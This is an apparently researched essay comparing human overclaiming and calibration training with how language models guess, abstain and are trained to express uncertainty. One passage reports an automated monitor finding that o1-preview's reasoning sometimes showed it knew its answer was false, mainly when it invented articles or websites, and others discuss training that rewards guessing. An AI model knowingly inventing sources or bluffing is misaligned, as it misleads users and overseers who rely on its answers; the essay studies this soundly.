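Paulhus and colleagues warned on their cover page that some items don't exist. None of these experiments repeats that warning, because all their questions have answers. The nearest equivalent is an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and models respond to it very differently. It cut the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%. Llama 3 8B's share fell from 96% to 0.2%, so it abstained on almost everything it knew. A warning about nonexistent items might have the same effect.

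Even a model that abstains often may choose the wrong questions to abstain on. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions, then offered them the same questions with the option to abstain. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65.1% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 16.9% and 14.1%. These rates give a d′ of 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Gemma, whose abstentions barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

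### Who is the strategist?

A student who guesses in an exam has worked out, or at least senses, that a guess can only help. If a model's guesses are strategic, someone must do the corresponding reasoning, though not necessarily the model.

Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model, each able to answer 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly without guessing. One version guesses on the rest and gets a tenth of them right, so it scores 46%, while a version that abstains scores 40%. The developer keeps the higher-scoring version. Training can also favor guessing if a lucky guess earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. Both processes can select for guessing without the developer intending it or the model calculating the expected reward.

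The resulting model has a habit of guessing, which persists even where guessing isn't rewarded. Kalai and colleagues write that models are always in "test-taking" mode, whereas people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty has value. This weakens the comparison with a student in an exam, who knows it is an exam and would probably not invent a birthday when talking to a friend. The early schooling that The Harvard Crimson blamed for bluffing is a closer match, because such drilling can teach a child to bluff even if the child has never thought about marks.

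The experiments with stated payoffs mostly support this explanation. A model that guessed strategically would not ignore a hundredfold increase in the penalty for wrong answers, or keep answering when the reward for not answering is 40 times the reward for a right answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that models lack the "strategic agency" to act on their doubts. The four leading models in the Nature experiment behaved more strategically, since they adjusted to the stakes, though too little. But honest people who are unsure do the same, so this is not evidence that those models bluff.

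Better evidence would be a model that gives answers it privately considers hopeless. Zong and colleagues added first the reward for abstaining and then the principles. As they did, GPT-5 mini began to withhold answers, mostly wrong ones that it rated at 10% to 40% confidence. So when a right answer only gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, it had been giving many answers that it would itself have rated as probably wrong. That fits bluffing better than honest error, but it also fits a habit of answering regardless of confidence. The model also rated the withheld answers only after it had said "I don't know", which may have lowered the ratings.

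A few models have written down their doubts before answering. In 2024, OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in the written reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, across more than 100,000 test prompts. In fewer than one response in 200, the reasoning contained signs that the model knew its answer was false. This happened mainly when users asked for articles, books or websites and the model, unable to look them up, made up plausible ones. By the definition used here, that is bluffing if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, which researchers can't assume. Most of the prompts gave the model no reason to confabulate, so the low rate doesn't show that bluffing is a rare cause of confabulation.

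### Are models bullshitting?

In the essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasts a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, with a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because its designers built it to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive the world and failing.

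The first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument gives this view some support. A base model learns what is plausible, and for a birthday it has never read, every date is about equally plausible. Three different dates in three attempts are what we would expect from a speaker who only needs to say something that sounds like a birthday.

In the 2025 study *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure language models' indifference to truth. Their index compares what a model asserts with its internal probability that the claim is true. The index is high when the two are unrelated. It is low for both an honest speaker and a consistent liar, because their assertions depend on the truth, though in opposite ways. Further training on human approval raised the index. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased some kinds of bullshit, such as empty rhetoric and statements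 that are true but misleading.

But the index can't fully separate indifference from eagerness. A model that tells customers that every product has the feature they want will score as indifferent, because its assertions don't vary with its beliefs. Yet it might have a belief about each product that some stronger pressure overrides, which would be closer to a bluff.

Most models withhold their right and wrong answers at different rates, which is the main evidence against the bullshit account. A speaker with no concern for truth would withhold both equally often, giving a d′ of 0. Gemma 4 31B had a d′ close to 0, but GPT-5 mini withheld about half of its wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones under the mildest of the table's rules that rewarded abstaining. Some models also have internal signals that make them decline questions about unfamiliar names, which is hard to reconcile with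 complete indifference to truth.

Defenders of the account could answer that tracking the truth is different from caring about it. A salesman may know which of his claims are false and make them anyway. But for Frankfurt, bullshit depends on what a speaker is trying to do, and it is unclear whether a model is trying to do anything when it names a date. Soft bullshit avoids this problem because it requires no aim. But the label then covers any text produced without concern for truth, including true statements, so it can't explain why a model gets Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong.

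## What makes people claim less and judge their knowledge better?

Prompts that made GPT-5 mini answer fewer questions did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Interventions against human overclaiming can have the same limitation, making people less willing to claim knowledge without making them better at telling what they know from what they don't. The warning about foils made students less willing to claim knowledge, but a good remedy would also help people see which claims to drop.

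### Answering to an audience

Accountability means expecting to justify a judgement to someone else. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) had 77 students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade it themselves. Some expected to defend their grades for ten minutes to a prize-winning graduate student in logic and English composition. The others learned that their grades were confidential. On a scale from 1 (F) to 9 (A), those who expected to defend their grades gave themselves 6.31 on average, and the others gave themselves 6.82.

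This difference was barely significant, but a second experiment found a larger one, 7.71 against 9.43 on an eleven-step scale. That difference appeared even when the student's audience was still in high school. In a third experiment, students who had to justify their grades in writing but stayed anonymous gave themselves an average of 7.94, close to the 8.27 of students who had nothing to justify. Those who had to defend their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. So students became more modest mainly because they were identifiable. A fourth experiment traced this effect to students expecting evaluation and thinking about their weaknesses.

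Job applicants, by contrast, claim to know more foils when an employer will see their answers. This may be because applicants filling out a questionnaire don't have to explain what solvency matrices are, whereas these students expected questions about every grade. The students' lower grades were not necessarily more accurate, because the experiments compared groups of students and didn't check each student's grade against an independent one. Accountability may have made poor writers less boastful but also made good writers too modest.

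Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on many kinds of judgement and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached their judgement and whose views they don't know. They then look for objections to their own reasoning. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree with it. In a simulated meeting in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate. Tetlock told Beck in an interview for The Atlantic that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

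Holding people accountable for their results as well as their reasoning may also improve their judgment. In a forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning alone.

### Explaining how things work

People can also discover gaps in their knowledge without an audience, by trying to explain something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), people rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Rozenblit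 and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

Part of the illusion may come from how the question is worded. Someone who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may say they know how it works, meaning that they know how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) found that people rate their understanding lower when the question makes clear that it is about the mechanism. People who give higher ratings without that clarification may be judging their knowledge correctly but answering an easier question.

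Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining a zip doesn't teach people about snow, so the exercise seems to have lowered their ratings generally. If most people overrate their knowledge, this makes most ratings more accurate, but someone who does understand snow will rate themselves too low. The effect looks more like a change of criterion, meaning how readily people claim knowledge, than better discrimination between what they know and what they don't.

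Trying to explain a foil probably would not reveal that it is invented, either. A person explaining a zip may get stuck on how the slider locks the teeth together. An invented word has no mechanism to get stuck on, and Fernberger's students wrote up to three pages about one such word, "psychoterminality".

### Marks for stating confidence

Certainty-based marking lets students answer a question and say how sure they are, whereas ordinary negative marking makes them choose between risking a penalty and leaving a blank. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes the scheme, which Gardner-Medwin used to teach physiology at University College London. Students give each answer a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3, which sets what they gain or lose. The averages in the table are for an answer with a chance p of being right.

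| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark | Pays best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | p | below 67% |
| 2 (mid) | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 67–80% |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 80% |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Level 2 gives a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 gives a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 4/5. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide from the teaching platform Moodle, gives the same thresholds.

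A wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so students who dislike risk no longer miss out on marks by leaving too many questions blank. Students who have never heard of psychoterminality no longer have a reason to sound sure about it, though they still have a reason to write an answer.

The scheme also rewards students for knowing which of their answers are right. Suppose two students each get 70% of a true/false test right. The first knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right. Choosing level 3 for the known answers and level 1 for the guesses earns this student an average of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 marks per question. The second is 70% sure of every answer and can average at most 4 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.8, by choosing level 2 throughout. Either student would average only 9 × 0.7 − 6 = 0.3 by choosing level 3 for every answer.

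Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006) reports that the university had used the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true/false questions. According to Gardner-Medwin's *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, the certainty levels make exam scores statistically more reliable, but students find the scores discouraging. The first student above would get only half the maximum marks for a paper that was 70% right.

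*Confidence Based Marking* argues that students facing a penalty will check whether they can justify an answer before they claim to be sure of it. This check may improve their judgement, but someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will still choose level 3 and lose six marks.

### Why honest reports score best

Gardner-Medwin calls this scheme "proper". A scoring rule is proper if people get their best average score by reporting the probability they really believe. Certainty-based marking distinguishes only three ranges of probability, while the Brier score, which meteorologists use to judge forecasts, can reward an exact one. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give its formula:

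score = (f − d)²

Here f is the stated probability of an event, and d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, she will score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. She expects rain seven times in ten, so her average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she scores 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.30. If she plays safe and says 50%, she always scores 0.25. More generally, if she believes the probability is p, her expected score is

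p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and she can't change it by what she says. The second part is a penalty for stating anything other than her belief, and it is zero only when f = p.

The error has to be squared because scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward forecasters for pretending to be certain. For events that happen 70% of the time, an honest forecast of 70% would have an average error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would average 0.30.

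A forecaster's average Brier score improves with better calibration and with better discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. But the forecaster can't tell from the score alone which of the two needs work.

### Feedback on one's own confidence

People are usually overconfident on general-knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise earlier studies in which people were right about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

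In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to correct this with intensive practice. Participants answered 200 two-option questions in each of 11 sessions and stated the probability that each answer was right. After each session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes reviewing a graph of their calibration and other measures with them. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. Stone and Opel point out that the feedback did not improve discrimination.

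Stone and Opel compared this kind of feedback with teaching people about the subject. Eighty-four students who knew little about art history saw 100 slides of artworks and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on the periods, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results before and after. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, in percentage points.

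| | Right answers, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence | 56.2% → 58.3% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Art history lecture | 57.0% → 71.4% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 |
| Neither | 58.2% → 60.4% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

Feedback on confidence nearly halved the students' overconfidence on the hard slides, mostly because they stopped using 0% and 100% and kept to probabilities between 30% and 70%. Their advantage over the untrained group was only just significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones, where they became slightly underconfident. They got no better at telling one period from another.

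The lecture clearly improved discrimination on the hard slides, but it also made students more overconfident on the easy ones, because their confidence grew faster than their knowledge. The finance students who claimed more invented terms after an introductory course had a similar problem. Discrimination here means telling one period from another, so the improvement doesn't show that students could tell which of their own answers were wrong.

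Telling people the right answers has mixed effects. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1987) in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In another study, giving people the answers on a vocabulary test made them more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that such feedback works only when it shows people how well they are doing overall. Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson may have made students more modest for the same reason.

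Feedback seems to be necessary for better calibration. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), people who predicted their performance on a memory task and then received feedback became better calibrated and made better choices about when to set reminders. Predicting without feedback did not significantly reduce their bias. Several earlier studies found that such feedback had little effect on behaviour.

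*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that American weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. They all repeatedly make the same kind of judgement and regularly find out whether they were right. This doesn't mean they would be well calibrated on questions outside their work, such as what the capital of Australia is.

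Short training can help ordinary forecasters too. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, ran a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

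Delaying a judgement can help people distinguish what they know from what they don't, without teaching them more about the subject. ASCB's *Encouraging Students to Monitor and Control their Learning* describes research by Van Overschelde and Nelson (2006), who asked people how likely they were to recall pairs they had studied. Delayed judgements separated the pairs people would recall from those they wouldn't more accurately than immediate judgements did, but the delayed judgements were less well calibrated. After a delay, people probably have to test their memory, which is a better guide to later recall than how familiar a pair feels just after they have read it.

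### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested their trained participants on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Calibration training may teach people to state lower confidence rather than to judge each answer better. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) found evidence for this among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. It taught them to imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and spinning a wheel that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they preferred the wheel, their stated confidence was too high, and if they preferred to bet on their answer, it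 was too low. The course also taught them to assume that they were wrong and explain why.

Before and after the course, the analysts judged true/false statements about the populations of large cities and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Over the two tests, only 56% of the ranges contained the right figure, so the analysts were badly overconfident. They were underconfident on the true/false statements, where their average confidence was 12 percentage points below their accuracy. The course made the ranges much better but increased the underconfidence. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

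After the course, the analysts were still overconfident in their ranges and had become even more underconfident in their true/false answers. These errors nearly cancelled out in the average over both tasks, where overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without improving monitoring. They note that it covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better. The study had no untrained comparison group.

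*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* provides more encouraging evidence. Participants practised telling similar images apart over eight sessions. One group received feedback on their accuracy, and the other on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Both groups performed about equally well on the task, but the second group's confidence became more closely related to their performance. This improvement carried over to new images and to a memory task. A general drop in confidence is less likely to explain this result than the analysts' results, because the improvement was in how closely confidence was related to accuracy.

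The evidence is less clear on how long such gains last. Stone and Opel tested their students within a single two-hour session, and half the analysts took the second test within a day of finishing the course.

### Predicting exam scores

University courses let researchers follow people's judgements over months. In *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course*, Osterhage, Usher and colleagues (2019) asked about 300 students to predict their score just before each of four exams. On the first exam, they expected 85% on average and got 71%. The gap shrank with every exam, and on the last one they scored 2.2 points higher than they expected.

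Among the lowest-scoring quarter, the average overestimate fell from 32 points to 6 over the semester. Grouping students by their score on the same exam they are predicting exaggerates such overestimates, for the reasons critics gave about the Dunning–Kruger effect, but the drop is still large. The share of students who overestimated their score by at least 10 points fell from 60% to 8%, though some overcorrected, and the share who underestimated by that much rose from none to 19%. About 5% of students overestimated by at least 10 points on every exam, and they were among the weakest in the class.

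The next semester, the same instructor tried to improve the first predictions. Students took a pretest, and 57% thought they had scored above 70%, but only 11% had. The instructor used this result to start a discussion of overconfidence, and a week later explained that rereading notes makes people feel they know more than they do. She encouraged students to test themselves with practice exams before looking at the answers.

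These students overestimated their first exam score by only 3.5 points, compared with 13.5 points for the previous semester's class. About 7 points of that improvement came from higher scores and only about 3 from lower predictions. The advice to practise may have helped them learn the material without making them much better judges of what they knew. Osterhage and colleagues could not assign students to semesters at random, so differences between the classes may also have contributed.

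Osterhage (2021), in *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, found that students who chose to take a practice test scored higher and predicted their scores better. However, these students may have differed from the others in other ways, and many of the lowest scorers remained miscalibrated. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (2023) found that predictions became more accurate between the first exam and the third because scores had risen. Weaker students' predictions remained less accurate than stronger students', and the gap did not change significantly over the semester.

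## Do the same measures work when language models are trained?

The measures that make people claim less have rough counterparts in training. Developers can penalise a model's wrong answers, reward honest statements of confidence, teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it has got wrong, or teach it new facts. As with people, these measures may only make the model claim less, or they may make it better at telling which of its answers are right.

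Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. Usually a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

### Penalties for wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed this scoring so that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. They call the method reinforced hesitation. Like a student under the same scoring, a model then raises its expected score by answering only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

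An invented example shows how the penalty should set the abstention rate. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, 70% on 20 and 30% on the other 20. With no penalty, it should answer everything, and it will get 77 right and 23 wrong. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, so it will decline the 20 hardest questions and get 71 right and 9 wrong. A penalty of 5 raises the threshold to 83%, so it will decline 40 questions and get 57 right and 3 wrong. A penalty of 20 raises the threshold to just over 95%, so it should decline everything.

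Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model, under each of five penalties on about 4,000 difficult competition maths problems. The table shows the results on 2,538 other problems. They don't report d′ or c, so the table's values for both are rough estimates based on how often the copy trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems that each of the other copies declined.

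| Penalty | Answer if p is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.2 | +0.1 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed only another 2.5 errors per 100 problems but eliminated 19 right answers. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study also lost more right answers for each error they avoided when the penalty was harsher.

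Larger penalties moved the criterion but did not improve discrimination, and if anything reduced it. But even with the smallest penalty, a model that had almost never abstained began to do so, mostly on problems it would otherwise have got wrong. The unpenalised copy correctly answered only a third of the problems that the penalty-1 copy declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems.

Some of this ability probably existed before the penalty. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was stuck, but then gave a wrong answer. A copy trained with a penalty of 1 wrote something similar about the same puzzle, then said "I don't know". Over repeated attempts at this puzzle, the penalty reduced wrong answers from 48% to 8% and right answers from 41% to about 22%. The penalty seems to have repaired control, since the model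 already expressed doubt without it but didn't act on that doubt.

The models did not learn a general rule for weighing risks. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model under varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the mildest penalty and the harshest. The rates of copies trained separately, each under one penalty, differed by 34 points. Each of these copies learned a habit that suited one marking scheme, unlike a student, who can read the scheme and adjust.

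### How many right answers a penalty costs

The penalty reduced right answers much more when the model was less accurate to begin with. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on medical exam questions, of which it got half right without a penalty. With a penalty of 2, wrong answers fell from 50% to 5%, but right answers fell from 50% to 16%. With a penalty of 5, right answers fell to 6%.

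These copies then answered longer questions, each describing a patient's case, from another medical exam. The penalty-2 copy was right on 73% of the questions it answered on the new exam, compared with 76% on the original. Its d′, estimated as before, was about 0.8 on the new exam and 0.9 on the original. So its discrimination carried over to a new kind of question, though not to a new field.

A penalty of 10 made the medical model abstain on more than 99% of questions. This was roughly in line with the rule, because at that penalty answering scores better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 91%, and no copy was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer. The logic puzzle result is harder to explain. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 answered no puzzles, even though the copy trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of those it answered. At that accuracy,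 answering would still score well above abstaining under a penalty of 20.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found the same problem with school-level maths. Before training, their small Qwen model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, times the reward for a right one. Two copies trained with a quarter of that penalty abstained on 1% and 3% of new problems. Two copies trained with four times that penalty abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the model had solved in all eight attempts before training.

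A student would keep answering the questions they always got right, but a model might not. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others. If "I don't know" scores better on most questions at first, the model may become more likely to say it everywhere. Once it has stopped answering, it gives no right answers for training to reward, so it can't recover. Some models start answering more often again before they stop completely. On the easier logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty-10 copy was abstaining 97% of the time about a quarter of the way through training, but only 10% of the time by the end.

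A milder penalty can work well for factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and took away one point for each error. Wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% of the test questions, while correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. When training counted "I don't know" as an error, another copy of the model stopped abstaining and got 57.2% wrong.

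Under this scoring, if the model's attempts at a question include only wrong answers and "I don't know", then "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If the attempts also include a right answer, the average rises, which can make abstaining less likely. Over many questions, the model can learn to abstain only where its attempts usually fail.

The improvement partly carried over to questions from other collections. On Natural Questions, which come from people's web searches, the share of right answers stayed at about 44% while wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%. A higher criterion alone would have eliminated some right answers, so training must also have improved the model's discrimination or the answers themselves.

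Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, in a version where the model could read retrieved documents. With this reward, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%, up from 50%. As with the larger penalties, right answers fell more than wrong ones. Right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%, and wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%.

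### Rewards for stating confidence honestly

Certainty-based marking pays students for knowing which of their answers are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B under a similar rule. The model gave an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and received

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, so the best confidence to state is the real chance of being right.

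An obviously wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score but earns nothing in total. An answer with a chance p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, or 0.36 when p is 0.6. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but if it were used as the penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would do better to give that instead.

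Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, on HotpotQA and on six datasets the model hadn't trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

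| | Right, HotpotQA | AUC | Calibration error | Right, new questions | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. Its accuracy and calibration error added up to almost exactly 100%, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% for almost every answer.

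The confidence reward improved calibration and discrimination and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On new questions, discrimination was almost as good, but the calibration error grew from 3 to 21 points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved their calibration but not their discrimination, so training helped this model more than feedback helped them. However, the model had more room to improve, and an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.7.

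Much of this information may already have been present in the probabilities the ordinary model gave to the words of its answers. On HotpotQA, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained to report it. On the new questions, however, they reached only 0.60, against 0.68 for stated confidence. The reward seems partly to have taught the model to report information already in its probabilities, and partly to have produced a judgement that generalised better to new questions.

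A developer can use a model's stated confidence to make it abstain, by withholding every answer below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this method with reinforced hesitation on their maths problems. With a penalty of 1, both methods gave about 87% right answers. With a penalty of 10, they made similar numbers of errors, but the confidence method gave only 42.7% right answers, compared with 62.9% for the model trained under that penalty. The confidence method's 91% threshold excluded many right answers because the model had stated too little confidence in them.

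The confidence method still has a practical advantage, because one model can serve users who need different thresholds. Reinforced hesitation required a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

### Training on the questions a model fails

People can improve their calibration after seeing how often they were wrong. R-Tuning, a method Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model's failures more directly. Developers find questions the model can't answer, then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples that answer those questions with "I don't know."

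Wei and colleagues built their own version to compare with TruthRL. They sampled 256 answers to each CRAG training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". The numbers below come from their version and may not match what the original would achieve.

The table compares the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, it shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that remained, relative to a model trained by the same method to answer everything. The d′ values are rough because two models trained separately won't get exactly the same questions right.

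| Questions | TruthRL: right kept | TruthRL: wrong kept | TruthRL: d′ | R-Tuning: right kept | R-Tuning: wrong kept | R-Tuning: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 90% | 28% | 1.9 | 89% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | 92% | 59% | 1.2 | 84% | 61% | 0.7 |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 32% | 1.4 | 76% | 38% | 1.0 |
| MuSiQue | 50% | 19% | 0.9 | 49% | 28% | 0.6 |

R-Tuning and TruthRL both taught the model to withhold mainly wrong answers, but TruthRL made it more selective. With Qwen2.5 7B, d′ on CRAG was about 1.6 for TruthRL and 0.8 for R-Tuning, though the two were much closer on the other collections. Models trained with either method were less selective on those collections. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, they withheld about half of the right answers.

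R-Tuning also lowered Llama's share of right answers on CRAG, from 40.1% to 25.8%. Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone lowered it to 28.9%, so most of the loss came from the fine-tuning rather than from saying "I don't know".

A worse failure appeared in school-level maths. Llama solved 83% of a set of word problems before training, but after R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. It had learned to say "I don't know" even to problems it could previously solve. Llama trained with TruthRL instead solved 84.6% and got 12.7% wrong, compared with 16.3% wrong before training.

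Wei and colleagues also adapted rejection sampling fine-tuning, which avoids some of the loss by training the model on its own reasoning. They selected reasoning that led to a right answer where the model could produce one, and reasoning that ended in "I don't know" where it couldn't. Llama kept its accuracy on CRAG, at 40.4%, but still got 48.1% of the questions wrong. RLKF, which uses reinforcement learning, lowered the shares of right and wrong answers to about a third each.

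Wei and colleagues also tried combining the approaches by giving TruthRL a full point for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed 256 times. This made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model's abilities changed during training. Feedback to students has the same weakness if it describes how they did months ago, but a model can change considerably within a single training run.

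### Teaching new facts

Introductory courses made students claim to know more invented terms. Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't learned may cause a similar problem, because it trains the model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first asked it each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

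The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat facts it already knew. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped there, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and it did worse on questions outside the training set.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

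accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned)

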